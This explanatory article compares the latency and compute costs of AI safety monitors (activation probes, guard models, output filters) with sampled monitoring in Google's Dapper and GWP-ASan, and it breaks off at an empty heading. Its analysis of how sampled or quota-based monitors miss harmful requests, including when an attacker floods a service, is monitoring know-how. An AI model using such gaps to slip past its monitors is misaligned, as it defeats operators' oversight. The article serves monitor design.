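# Latency budgets for AI safety monitors: average cost, cost per request, and when checking a sample is enough

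## What a safety monitor costs and how the cost is counted

A safety monitor is a computation that runs alongside a deployed AI model and scores requests, outputs or actions for harm. When a score passes a threshold, the surrounding software refuses the request, cuts the answer short or alerts a person. AI companies run such monitors because training a model to refuse harmful requests is not reliable enough on its own. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) gives this reason for Google DeepMind's work on monitors.

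Every monitor uses computing power, and many make the user wait. A latency budget is the operator's limit on this extra wait, usually set as a share of the time the model takes by itself. An operator can stay within the budget by using a monitor that needs less computation, running the monitor after the answer is sent, or checking only some requests. Software engineers faced much the same choice before language models existed, when they had to decide how much tracing and error-checking to run on a live service.

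### How a language model serves a request

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a request arrives, the model first processes the whole prompt in one pass, a phase called prefill. For every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state or activation, which encodes information about the text so far. In the next phase, decoding, the model produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through all the layers. These passes must happen in sequence because each token depends on the ones before it, so a long answer takes a long time even on fast hardware.

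A user notices three kinds of delay. The time to first token runs from sending the request to seeing the first word. The time between tokens determines how fast the rest of the text appears. The total time is roughly the time to first token plus the time between tokens multiplied by the number of tokens that follow. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a total time of 19.32 seconds for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), running on a single data-centre graphics processor. The prompt was 1,000 tokens long and the answer 1,024, so the total works out to about 19 milliseconds for each token of the answer.

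The product determines which of the three times matters. Someone chatting starts to read at the first token and hardly minds if the last one comes a second later. Only the total time matters for a program that needs the complete answer before it can continue. Base latency (L) is the total time with no monitor running.

### Where a monitor can sit

A monitor can screen the prompt before it reaches the model. The model then generates nothing for a refused request. This kind of monitor works with any model, even one that another company hosts and whose internals outsiders can't read. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes such a filter.

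A monitor can also run alongside the model. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the model's hidden states as input. Since the model computes those states anyway, the probe adds very little computation. However, it can't run until prefill has begun, and it works only with the model it was trained for.

A third place for a monitor is between the output and the user, where a filter reads the finished answer, or each chunk of it, before release. This conflicts with streaming, which shows words as they are generated. The operator either holds text back until the filter has finished or releases it first, in which case the user may have read something harmful before the verdict arrives. ADTGuard is meant to avoid that choice by checking every token before release.

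Last, a monitor can read the record minutes or days after delivery. This is too late to stop the user from reading the output, but the operator can still close an account, repair damage or fix the weakness that let the output through.

Monitors can also be blocking or asynchronous, and their position alone does not determine which. A blocking monitor must return its verdict before the output appears or the action takes effect. An asynchronous monitor lets the output or action go ahead and returns its verdict later. For example, a probe that runs during generation can hold up every token, or it can raise an alarm while the text continues to appear. Only a blocking monitor can stop an output or action it has flagged before any of it takes effect. It is also the only kind that makes the user wait by design, although an asynchronous monitor can slow a busy service if it runs on the same hardware.

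### Computation and waiting are separate costs

Compute overhead is the extra computation that a monitor uses, as a share of the model's own. Latency overhead is the extra waiting time it causes. The two coincide only when the monitor and the model run one after another, so that all the monitor's running time adds to the wait. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) gives the total latency for this arrangement as the sum of the times taken by the prompt filter, the model and the response filter, plus a network delay for each filter that runs as an outside service.

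When a monitor runs in parallel, it delays the user only if its running time M exceeds the time T at which the output it guards would be ready anyway. The extra wait is then M − T. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) measured no added latency in an experiment on models that compute over encrypted data. Three guards ran on a second graphics processor while the main model wrote a 200-token answer, and all three finished before it did. Parallel guards can still reduce capacity. When one of them, Llama Guard, shared a batch with the user requests, a system with room for sixteen requests held eight requests and eight guard runs. This halved the number of users served at a time without making any of them wait longer.

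That zero also depends on measuring latency up to the release of the complete answer, as the experiment did. In a streaming service, a blocking guard would have to finish before the first token is released, so the long decoding phase would not hide its latency.

Conversely, a monitor can use little computation and still cause a visible wait. In the Anthropic study *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested a "suffix probe", which appends to the prompt a question about whether the text contains harmful biological information and then reads the hidden state at the end of that question. They estimated that it uses about 3% as much computation as the main model. But the main model has to process the extra text, which can delay the first token. A separate classifier that uses 25% as much computation as the main model can run in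 parallel with it and need not delay anything. An operator who most wants a fast first token may well prefer the classifier, although it uses about eight times as much computation as the probe and so costs more to run.

ADTGuard is a starker example. Its trainable part has 15.6 million parameters, about 0.2% of the model it guards, but it raised the total time from 19.32 to 21.71 seconds, or 12.4%, because it delayed each of the 1,024 tokens by 2.33 milliseconds. Wei and colleagues measured this with a single request on the processor and every check left on, so the result does not show how the delay changes on a busy server.

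### The budget rule

Suppose that an operator picks a fraction f of requests at random and that the check adds m milliseconds to each request picked. Out of N requests, f × N bear the cost, and the extra waiting adds up to f × N × m. Spread over all N requests, that is f × m each. This is the amortised overhead, while m is the per-request overhead. If the operator will let the average wait grow by a share b of base latency, then

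f × m ≤ b × L, and therefore m ≤ bL / f.

Take a model that answers in 2,000 milliseconds and a budget of 5%. The average wait may grow by 100 milliseconds, and the sampling rate decides how much one check may cost:

| Sampling rate f | Most that one check may add | Wait if checked | Wait if not checked | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 ms | 2,100 ms | none unchecked | 2,100 ms |
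| 5% | 2,000 ms | 4,000 ms | 2,000 ms | 2,100 ms |
| 1% | 10,000 ms | 12,000 ms | 2,000 ms | 2,100 ms |

All three rows meet the same budget, but the rule limits only the average delay, not the delay on any single request. At a sampling rate of 1%, a user whose request is checked waits six times as long as everyone else. A service that guaranteed an answer within five seconds would miss that guarantee once in every hundred requests, even though its average delay was within budget. An operator that makes such a guarantee needs a separate cap on m. With a cap of 500 milliseconds, for instance, sampling below 20% still saves money but no longer allows a slower and more thorough check.

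The same inequality works for computation, with L and m in processor-seconds instead of waiting time. An average is the right thing to bound here because the operator pays for the total computation, regardless of which requests used it. An asynchronous monitor has only this budget to meet, so sampling suits it better than it suits a monitor that makes people wait.

The rule assumes that requests are chosen at random. If the software tends to pick long conversations, the checks cost more than they would for average requests, and m has to be the average over the requests actually picked. The rule also has no term for harm, and a random 1% of requests will include only about 1% of the harmful ones.

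### What the main kinds of monitor cost

Probes use far less computation than other kinds of monitor. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that reads the hidden states of the prompt's last token at several layers, and estimates that it uses less than 0.001% as much computation as prefill. For their simplest probes, Cunningham and colleagues use a figure of 0.1% of the main model's computation, which they call illustrative because Anthropic keeps the details of its models secret. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job.

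How much waiting time a monitor adds depends on how it is engineered. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a probe built into the software that serves the model and tested with up to 32 requests at once. Scoring every token lengthened the time between tokens by less than 0.5%. When the probe also read the prompt, the time to first token grew by about 1 to 2%, though some of those measurements varied by several percentage points from round to round. The 0.5% figure can't be compared directly with ADTGuard's 12%, because SingProbe guarded a model with 124 billion parameters and ADTGuard one with 8 billion, on different hardware, and the percentage depends on how slow the model was without the monitor.

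A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, so a separate guard model with a tenth as many parameters as the main model adds about a tenth as much computation when it reads the same text. The four guard models in the study by Cunningham and colleagues used 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much computation as the largest model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* cites earlier measurements for guard models of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn of conversation, a range too wide to treat them as a single category of latency. The time depends a good deal on what the guard writes. The guard in *Protect* (2025) gives its verdict before its explanation, so the software can act on the verdict after a median of 65 milliseconds for text.

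The most expensive monitor is a general language model that is instructed to act as a judge instead of being specially trained for it. Kramár and colleagues note that it can double the cost of the service if it is about as capable as the model it monitors. Letting a monitor reason in writing before it decides also adds time. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) cites a 2025 measurement by Sreedhar and colleagues, in which free reasoning made a guard take 170.7% longer than the same kind of guard without reasoning. Limiting the reasoning to one sentence reduced the increase to 34.9%. Both percentages are relative to the guard's own time, not that of the model it protects.

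Figures from separate papers rarely share hardware or text lengths, so even a small test of several monitors in one set-up is useful. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) reports such a test, using a model with 3 billion parameters that read a prompt and produced one token. The model took 26.4 milliseconds alone and between 29.7 and 40.3 with a probe, depending on the probe's design. Running a separate guard model first raised the total to 88.3 milliseconds for the smallest guard and 123.2 for the largest, Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters. The simplest probe had only about 3,000 parameters but still added about 3 milliseconds, presumably because fetching the hidden states and starting another step take time even when there is little arithmetic to do. All these overheads look large as percentages because the model produced only one token. The added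 milliseconds are a better guide, since the monitor checks the prompt once, however long the answer is.

In the one matched comparison, the monitors that use less compute were less accurate. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, scored the same answers with probes and with monitors that read the text, and set each threshold to give 1% false alarms on a calibration set. On new answers, a probe that averages over all tokens caught 89.6% of the harmful ones and flagged 3.9% of the harmless ones. A guard model they fine-tuned on the same data caught 92.8% and flagged 0.2%. On a service with mostly harmless traffic, the difference in false alarms would matter more than the difference in catches.

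The budget rule gives very different sampling rates for these monitors. In the service with a two-second answer and a 5% latency budget, Llama Guard 3, with its measured 97 extra milliseconds, could just fit in a check of every prompt while the model waits. A guard that takes 1,430 milliseconds, the slow end of the cited range, could make only 7% of requests wait for its verdict. A judge that uses as much compute as the model itself, run after delivery on a 5% compute budget, could read one answer in twenty. A probe that uses 0.1% as much compute as the model could read every answer and use only 2% of that budget.

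## Google's Dapper: sampling requests to stay within a latency budget

Google engineers had to choose a sampling rate for Dapper, a tool that records how a request travels through the company's servers. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) described the tool after more than two years of use. Dapper helps engineers find slow or faulty software rather than harm, but it too monitors live services and slows them down. One of those services was web search, whose users are sensitive to delay.

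### What Dapper records and why it takes time

A web search may go out to hundreds of query servers, each with its own piece of the index, and to other systems that check spelling or choose advertisements. An engineer who sees only the total time can't tell which server or system caused a delay. Dapper therefore gives each traced request an identifying number, which the servers pass along whenever they call one another. For each call, Dapper logs a span, a record of when the call started and ended and which earlier call caused it. Spans with the same number form a tree, called a trace, that shows where the time went. For privacy, Dapper leaves out the content of the calls unless a developer chooses to add some.

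Creating and closing a span takes about 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Writing spans to the server's disk adds the most overhead. Dapper groups these writes and performs them in the background, so the traced program does not wait for them. This makes Dapper an asynchronous monitor that shares hardware with the service it traces. Sigelman and colleagues found that these writes could still noticeably slow a busy program, especially when Dapper traced every request.

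Google measured the effect of tracing on a web-search cluster at six sampling rates. The third column of the table gives the budget rule's prediction from the first measurement, assuming the slowdown is proportional to the share of searches traced.

| Searches traced | Change in average latency | Predicted from the first row | Change in average throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | +16.3% | | −1.48% |
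| 1 in 2 | +9.40% | +8.2% | −0.73% |
| 1 in 4 | +6.38% | +4.1% | −0.30% |
| 1 in 8 | +4.12% | +2.0% | −0.23% |
| 1 in 16 | +2.12% | +1.0% | −0.08% |
| 1 in 1,024 | −0.20% | +0.02% | −0.06% |

The measurement error was 2.5% for latency and 0.15% for throughput (the number of searches the cluster completes per second). The slowdown from tracing 1 search in 16 was within that error, as was the apparent speed-up in the last row. Tracing 1 search in 1,024 still gave engineers enough traces to work with, and the first production version of Dapper used that rate throughout Google.

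The measured slowdown is one to two percentage points above the prediction at each sampling rate from 1 in 2 down to 1 in 16. Each gap is within the measurement error, but all four are in the same direction, so sampling may have reduced the slowdown by less than predicted. An operator with a 5% budget who relied on the prediction would have traced 1 search in 4 and measured a slowdown of 6.4%. It is safer to measure the delay at the sampling rate the service will use.

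Full tracing still slows services, even on faster hardware. *PonyTail* (2026) describes a profiler that uses the processor's own tracing features to find out why some requests are slow. When it traced every request, it slowed the tested services by 16.5% on average. This is close to Dapper's 16.3% only by coincidence, since the tools record different things on different machines.

### Fixing the number of traces instead of the fraction

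A single sampling rate for all services worked well only for the busy ones. At 1 in 1,024, a service that handles 20 requests a second produces one trace about every 51 seconds and may miss important events, even though tracing every request would add little load. When Sigelman and colleagues wrote, Google was introducing adaptive sampling, which sets a target number of traces per unit of time and adjusts the sampling rate to meet it. With a target of 10 traces a second, the service with 20 requests a second would trace half of them, and one with 100,000 a second would trace 1 in 10,000. Dapper stores the sampling probability with each trace, so an analyst knows that a trace sampled at 1 in 10,000 represents about 10,000 requests.

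Adaptive sampling limits how much work the monitor does per second, so the fraction of requests it samples falls when traffic surges. This suits tracing because machines have the least spare capacity then. A safety monitor with a fixed quota would check the smallest share of requests during a surge, even if an attacker had caused the surge by sending thousands of them.

Google also had a storage budget. Even after sampling, its clusters produced more than a terabyte of trace data a day, and engineers wanted to keep it for at least two weeks. The collection system therefore sampled again. It computed a number between 0 and 1 from each trace's identifier and kept the trace only if the number fell below a set limit. All spans of a trace share an identifier, so the system kept or dropped whole traces. Operators could change this limit in one place, whereas changing the first sampling rate meant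 updating every program that used Dapper.

### What the average hides

Dapper writes in the background, so its delay can fall on any search that shares the machine, whereas a blocking check puts its whole delay on the request being checked. In the running example, a two-second check on 5% of requests keeps the average within budget but doubles the wait for those requests.

Percentiles make such delays visible. The p99 is the waiting time that 99% of requests stay below, and the p99.9 is the equivalent for 99.9%. Engineers call these high percentiles tail latency. Delimitrou and Marty, in *Tales of the Tail*, describe it as the defining performance metric for interactive services since cloud computing began. If every unchecked answer takes exactly 2,000 milliseconds, the same check has these effects at three sampling rates:

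| Sampling rate | Average wait | p99 | p99.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,100 ms | 4,000 ms | 4,000 ms |
| 0.5% | 2,010 ms | 2,000 ms | 4,000 ms |
| 0.05% | 2,001 ms | 2,000 ms | 2,000 ms |

Checking 5% of requests doubles the p99, but checking fewer than 1% leaves it unchanged, and the delay shows up only in the p99.9. In a real service, though, answer times vary, so even checking 0.5% of requests would raise the p99 slightly. If the checked requests all became the slowest, the new p99 would be roughly the old p99.5.

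If the operator ran a 20-second check on 0.5% of requests, one user in 200 would wait 22 seconds, and the delay would not be apparent from the average or the p99.

Rare slow responses matter more when one request depends on many servers. *The Tail at Scale*, a 2013 article by Jeffrey Dean and Luiz André Barroso, who also worked on Dapper, gives the example of a server that usually answers in 10 milliseconds but takes at least a second once in a hundred times. If a request needs answers from 100 such servers at once, the chance that all of them are fast is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so 63% of requests take at least a second. In a real Google service, the p99 was 10 milliseconds for a single randomly chosen server and 140 milliseconds for all servers to finish. Waiting for the slowest 5% of servers accounted for half of the 140 milliseconds.

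The same arithmetic applies to blocking checks. If each of 100 servers independently picks 1% of its work to check, 63% of users would wait for at least one check. If the software instead chooses once, when the request arrives, and passes that choice to all the servers, only 1% of users wait and the amount of checking stays the same. Tracing systems choose once per request, mainly to get complete traces.

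When calls run one after another, occasional checks can raise the p99 latency of the whole task by a smaller percentage than that of a single call. Suppose a program makes 50 two-second calls to the model in sequence, and each call has a 5% chance of a check that adds two seconds. The task takes 100 seconds without checks and averages 105 with them. About 92% of tasks include at least one check, but only about 1% include seven or more, which add at least 14 seconds. The p99 therefore rises by about 14% for the task, whereas it doubles for a single call.

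Some remedies for tail latency don't work for a sampled check. Dean and Barroso recommend sending a second copy of a slow request to another server and using whichever answer comes first. In one Google test, this cut the 99.9th-percentile latency from 1,800 to 74 milliseconds with only 2% more requests. It works because the delay usually comes from interference on one machine. If the delay comes from a blocking check, the second copy must either go through the same check and be delayed too, or skip it, which defeats the purpose of the monitor. Google's search also leaves out advertisements or spelling suggestions that arrive too late, but leaving out a late safety check would let the request through unchecked.

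### What extra work does to a busy service

So far the examples have assumed that a check delays only the request it examines. On shared hardware it also delays the requests waiting behind it. The simplest model of this is a single server that handles one request at a time, with requests arriving at random and taking randomly varying amounts of work. If S is the average time the server needs for a request and ρ (rho) is the share of time it is busy, then the average response time, including the wait in the queue, is

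S / (1 − ρ).

At 80% utilisation, the response time is S / 0.2, or 5S. If monitoring adds 5% to the average work per request and the operator adds no capacity, S becomes 1.05S and utilisation rises to 84%. The response time is then 1.05S / 0.16, or about 6.56S, which is about 31% longer, even for users whose requests no monitor read. The increase would be about 11% at 50% utilisation and 91% at 90%. If the operator makes the server 5% faster, the response time returns to 5S.

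At 80% utilisation, most language-model services slow down less than the formula predicts. They run on many processors and handle many requests at once, so a new request rarely has to wait for one particular job to finish. But any service slows sharply as it nears full capacity. An asynchronous monitor on the same hardware adds to the load just as a blocking one does, so its compute budget also affects latency.

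Queueing may also help explain why tracing every request reduced the throughput of Google's search cluster by only 1.5% but raised latency by 16.3%. The queueing formula gives roughly these figures at 90% utilisation. Waiting for the slowest of many servers could have the same effect, and we can't tell the two causes apart from averages alone.

Giving monitoring work a lower priority can limit the damage. The program that collects Dapper's logs runs at the lowest priority the operating system offers, and Dean and Barroso suggest putting work that a user is waiting for ahead of other work. This helps an asynchronous monitor as long as the service has quiet periods when the monitor can catch up.

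### Why sampling suits tracing, and where it falls short

Low sampling rates worked for Dapper because engineers were mostly looking for patterns. Sigelman and colleagues argue that on a busy service, a notable pattern that occurs once will occur thousands of times, so engineers who miss one trace will get a similar one later. Missing a trace also does no harm by itself, because the user still gets the search results and the engineer learns of the problem a little later. A harmful answer from an AI model, however, can do damage the first time, even if nothing like it happens again.

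Dapper can miss rare failures, however, because it decides whether to trace a request when it arrives, before anyone can know whether it will go wrong. Engineers now call this head sampling. According to *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025), widely used tracing tools commonly make this choice at random, at a fixed rate such as 5%. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*, a guide from an open-source project that maintains such tools, notes that head sampling can't guarantee a trace of every request that contains an error.

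For that, the guide recommends tail sampling, which means choosing whether to keep a request's trace after all or most of its spans have arrived. "Tail" here refers to the end of the request, not tail latency. A typical rule keeps every trace with an error, every unusually slow trace and a small random share of the rest. This saves storage and engineers' time, but the software has to record every request and send each record to a central collector before discarding most of them.

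Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2023) compared head and tail sampling in *The Benefit of Hindsight*, using a test system of 93 connected services in which a random 1% of requests counted as problem cases. Head sampling at 1% barely affected peak throughput but caught only about 1% of the problem cases. Tail sampling caught almost all of them at 1,000 requests a second but lowered peak throughput by 14%. It also overloaded the collector, and at 3,000 requests a second it obtained complete traces for only 28% of the problem cases. When the services had to wait for the collector to accept each record, fewer records went missing at moderate loads, but peak throughput fell by 42%.

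Hindsight, the system built by Zhang and colleagues, records every request in each server's memory and sends a trace to the collector only when the software detects a symptom such as an error or a long delay. It caught 99 to 100% of the problem cases and reduced peak throughput by less than 3.5%. Detection has to be quick because new records overwrite old ones, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that one gigabyte of memory per server holds about a minute of records. The test software labelled the problem requests itself, so the catch rates measure how well each method collects traces that have already been flagged, not how well it would recognise a fault.

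Recognizing which requests matter is difficult even in tracing. *Gleaner* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request that finished on time and reported success, although its log contained an error message from a serious configuration failure. A sampler that uses only timing and status would discard that trace. The Gleaner sampler also uses the log messages and takes 0.74 milliseconds per trace. In tests with deliberately introduced faults, diagnostic tools were 42 to 107% more accurate at finding the cause when given only the 1% of traces Gleaner selected than when given the next-best sampler's selection. They were also more accurate than when given all the traces.

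## GWP-ASan: what a random sample finds and what it lets through

GWP-ASan is a family of tools that find memory errors in software already in use. Like Dapper, these tools examine a small random share of events on live systems, but they are closer to a safety monitor because they look for faults that attackers can exploit. Google introduced the first version in 2018, and Apple, Meta and Mozilla have since run variants. The paper *GWP-ASan* (Serebryany, Denton and colleagues, 2023) describes how the tools work and what they found over several years of use.

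### How GWP-ASan guards a piece of memory

A C or C++ program requests a block of memory to store data and releases the block when it has finished. Each request is called an allocation. The languages don't check that the program uses its blocks correctly. In a buffer overflow, the program reads or writes beyond the end of a block. In a use-after-free, it uses a block it has already released, which may by then hold other data. Either error can crash the program, silently corrupt its data or make it vulnerable to attack.

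GWP-ASan adapts Electric Fence, a debugging tool from 1987 that uses the processor to detect these errors. Processors manage memory in pages, typically of 4 or 16 kilobytes, and can make any page inaccessible. A guarded block gets a page to itself, with an inaccessible guard page on either side. If the program accesses a guard page, the processor raises a fault immediately. When the program releases the block, the block's page also becomes inaccessible, so any later use raises a fault. Electric Fence guarded every allocation, which could make a program use 100 times as much memory and slow it by a similar factor.

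GWP-ASan guards a few allocations chosen at random. In the simplest version, a counter starts at a random number and drops by one with each allocation. When it reaches zero, GWP-ASan guards that allocation and draws a new number. Every other allocation needs only one extra subtraction and one comparison. For each guarded block, GWP-ASan also records which code requested it and which code released it, so developers can usually fix a bug without reproducing it.

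GWP-ASan misses some errors even on the blocks it guards. A 32-byte block leaves more than 4,000 bytes of its page unused, and a small overflow into that space raises no fault. GWP-ASan therefore places each block at random at the start or end of its page, so an overflow of a few bytes has a roughly even chance of hitting a guard page. In AI monitoring terms, its recall is below 100% on the allocations it checks.

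Trail of Bits' *Use GWP-ASan to detect exploits in production environments* (2025) reports timings for a program that mostly allocates and releases memory. The table's last column gives the budget rule's prediction, calculated from how much guarding every allocation slows the program.

| Allocations guarded | Running time | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.068 s | |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.093 s | 0.091 s |
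| 1 in 100 | 0.284 s | 0.302 s |
| 1 in 10 | 2.117 s | 2.408 s |
| all | 23.470 s | |

The predictions are within 14% of the measurements, much closer than for Dapper, probably because a single program on one processor has no queues or slow servers to wait for. Guarding every allocation made this program 345 times slower, so with a 5% budget it could guard only about 1 in 6,900. Most programs spend far less of their time on allocation, so they can guard a larger share within the same budget. LLVM's *GWP-ASan*, the documentation of a widely used open-source version, lists a default rate of 1 in 5,000.

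Guarded blocks also take up memory, which is scarce on phones, so Android samples processes (running programs) as well as blocks. Serebryany and colleagues report that Android turns GWP-ASan on for 1 in 128 process launches and guards at most 16 blocks at a time in each process. This uses about 140 kilobytes on an average device. Apple aims for an average of one protected process for every two devices. Meta's apps sample 1 allocation in 1,000 by default. On Google's servers, engineers could not detect any effect on performance at the rate they chose.

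### What the tools found, and whom they protected

Even at these low rates, GWP-ASan has found thousands of bugs that earlier testing missed. Google fixed more than 300 in its server software in 2019 and more than 550 in 2023. In the Chrome browser, GWP-ASan led to 271 bug reports, and developers judged that attackers might be able to exploit 176 of the bugs. Apple had fixed 1,438 by September 2023, including some in code that had not changed for over 20 years.

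The large number of users makes up for the low sampling rate. Android Developers' *GWP-ASan* explains that if a few thousand users each trigger a bug once, the developer gets about one report. Suppose a bug occurs once a day on each of a million phones, and GWP-ASan runs in every process and guards 1 allocation in 5,000. Developers would get up to 200 reports a day, more than enough to find the fault. The error would go unnoticed that day on at least 999,800 phones, whose users would benefit only when they received a repaired version.

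For this reason Serebryany and colleagues state that GWP-ASan is "not a security mitigation". An attacker who exploits a bug on one phone will almost certainly hit an unguarded block. Android also has a mode, active on about 1% of app launches, in which GWP-ASan reports an error and then lets the memory corruption go ahead, so that apps with old bugs don't start crashing when users update their phones. Trail of Bits warn that an attack could succeed in this mode even after GWP-ASan has detected the error.

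Random sampling misses most rare bugs. In data from Google's servers, Android and Chrome, about half of the detected bugs appeared only once, and another quarter appeared between two and ten times. Serebryany and colleagues suspect that many more bugs occur too rarely for the tools to have caught them.

### The chance of catching repeated harm

The same arithmetic applies to an AI service that checks a random fraction f of its requests. The monitor catches a harmful request only if the sample includes it, which has probability f, and the monitor recognises it, which has probability r (the monitor's recall). The chance of missing one harmful request is therefore 1 − fr. If n harmful requests arrive independently, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − fr)^n, and the chance of catching at least one is

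1 − (1 − fr)^n.

The first detection comes on average at harmful request number 1/(fr). For a monitor with a recall of 0.9, this gives:

| Sampling rate | Chance of catching a single case | Chance of at least one catch in 50 | First catch, on average | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | almost 100% | 1st | 2 |
| 5% | 4.5% | 90% | 22nd | 66 |
| 1% | 0.9% | 36% | 111th | 332 |
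| 0.1% | 0.09% | 4.4% | 1,111th | 3,328 |

At a 5% sampling rate, about 21 harmful requests get through before the monitor catches one. If a weakness in the model produces 10,000 harmful answers a month, even a 0.1% sample will almost certainly reveal it. But if the worst harm of the year comes from a single request, a 5% sample has more than a 95% chance of missing it.

Real monitors consistently miss some kinds of harmful request, but the formula treats every miss as chance. It assumes that a monitor that overlooked one harmful request still has a 90% chance of recognising the next. *The Chromium Chronicle #8* (Tsyrklevich, 2019) explains that GWP-ASan covers only memory that the program requests while it runs (the heap), not the stack, where functions keep their temporary data. For an error on the stack, r is zero, so GWP-ASan will never report it, however many people use the program.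 Serebryany and colleagues estimate from pre-release testing that one kind of stack error is about 40% as common as use-after-free errors on the heap.

An AI monitor with a recall of 0.9 might likewise detect nine kinds of harm every time and never detect a tenth. If all 50 harmful requests are of the same kind, chosen at random from the ten, checking a 5% sample has an 83% probability of catching at least one, compared with 90% if the monitor missed each request independently. With more harmful requests, the 83% rises towards 90% but can't exceed it.

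### What it means to find nothing

When reviewers read a random sample of n requests and find no harm, the true rate of harm could still be above zero, but the rule of three gives an upper limit. If a fraction p of all requests is harmful, the chance that all n in the sample are harmless is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A rate above 3/n would have produced at least one harmful request in the sample more than 95% of the time.

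*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their new keyhole operations had no complications. The paper gives the rule for samples of more than 30 patients.

An AI service that handles a million requests and reviews 5% of them reads 50,000. If the reviewer finds none harmful, the upper limit is 3/50,000, or 60 harmful requests in a million. This assumes a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer recognises only 90% of harmful requests, the limit rises to 3/(50,000 × 0.9), or about 67 in a million. To lower the limit to one in a million, a perfect reviewer would have to read three million requests without finding any harm. At a 5% sampling rate, the service would have to handle 60 million requests.

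### Deming's all-or-none rule

The statistician W. Edwards Deming considered how many incoming parts a factory should inspect. According to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), which summarises a chapter of his book *Out of the Crisis*, the cheapest policy is to inspect either every part or none. Inspecting every part is cheaper when the share of defective parts is above the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing a product that contains a defective one, and inspecting none is cheaper when the share is below it.

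In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. A defective circuit cost $30 to repair later, so testing would have paid only if more than 1 circuit in 100 was defective. The actual figure was 15 in 100,000. The tests cost the company almost $18 more per television than they saved. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for 25 cents or correct a mistake later for $500. Checking paid if more than 1 transaction in 2,000 contained a mistake. About 1 in 1,000 did, so the store saved money by checking them all.

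To adapt the rule to AI requests, let c be the cost of one check and H the average loss from one harmful request that gets through. If the service checks a fraction f of requests, and a check that recognises harm prevents the whole loss, the expected cost per request is

fc + pH(1 − fr) = pH + f(c − prH).

On the right-hand side, f only multiplies (c − prH). If prH is greater than c, each check saves more than it costs, so the operator should check every request. If prH is less than c, the operator should check none. If the two are equal, every sampling rate costs the same.

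Suppose that a check costs $0.0002, one request in a million is harmful and the monitor's recall is 0.9. The break-even loss is then 0.0002 / (0.000001 × 0.9), or about $222 per case. The expected cost per million requests on either side of that figure is:

| Loss per harmful case | No checks | Random 5% | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $105.50 | $210 |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $965 | $300 |

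In this model, checking a random sample is never the best choice. When checks are worthwhile, a 5% sample gets only 5% of the net benefit of checking everything, and when they aren't, it still incurs 5% of the net loss.

c should include the cost of false alarms. The guard model in the comparison by Guan and colleagues flagged 0.2% of harmless answers. If each false alarm cost the operator 10 cents in lost business or staff time, the average cost per request would rise by $0.0002, which would double c and raise the break-even loss to about $444.

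The model also assumes that the operator can afford to check everything. If the budget covers an expensive monitor for only 5% of requests and checks are worthwhile, checking a random 5% is better than checking none, but it is still a poor use of the money. With a recall of 0.9, the monitor would stop 4.5% of harmful requests. A monitor cheap enough to read all the traffic would stop more with a recall of only 0.05. The operator could also keep the expensive monitor and send it the 5% of requests that look most doubtful.

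### Sampling as a way to learn the rate

To apply Deming's rule, an operator has to know p, and a random sample helps estimate it. SPC for Excel cautions that even under a policy of no inspection, a factory must check enough parts to know that the supplier's process remains stable. In a 1985 article on Deming's rule, Papadakis likewise calls continuous monitoring of the process a critical assumption. The long-term goal was to improve production until full inspection could stop, but in several of the industrial cases he analysed, full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

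A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the rate of harm that reviewers can recognise, because every request is equally likely to be in it. Reports from users or from a filter don't, because they include only the harm that users noticed or the filter flagged. A service that filters every request can also have a more careful reviewer read a random sample of what the filter let through, to estimate how much harm the filter misses.

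To show with 95% confidence that a harm is too rare to be worth checking for, an operator must spend three times the loss from one harmful case, whatever the monitor's price or accuracy. Under Deming's rule, going without checks is right when p is below c/(rH). By the rule of three, if n reviews find nothing, the upper limit on p is 3/(nr). That limit falls to the break-even rate when n = 3H/c, and since each review costs c, the total is 3H. This is about $667 for a loss of $222, and $30 million for a loss of $10 million, which means 150 billion reviews at $0.0002 each.

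The 95% limit is cautious, so an operator who uses it as p in the cost rule will check too much. After 50,000 harmless reviews, the limit of 60 in a million gives a break-even loss of only $3.70. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that conservative estimates like this may backfire when they are used in later decisions. For a decision with linear costs, the appropriate figure is the average of all possible rates, weighted by how plausible each one is.

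That average depends on what the operator believed before the review. If every rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely, the average after 50,000 harmless reviews is about 20 in a million, which gives a break-even loss of $11. Another standard starting assumption, which gives more weight to rates near zero and near 100%, halves the average and doubles the break-even loss to $22. The article recommends using whatever real information exists, which for an AI service could include results from earlier models or similar products.

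### When one detection leads to a repair

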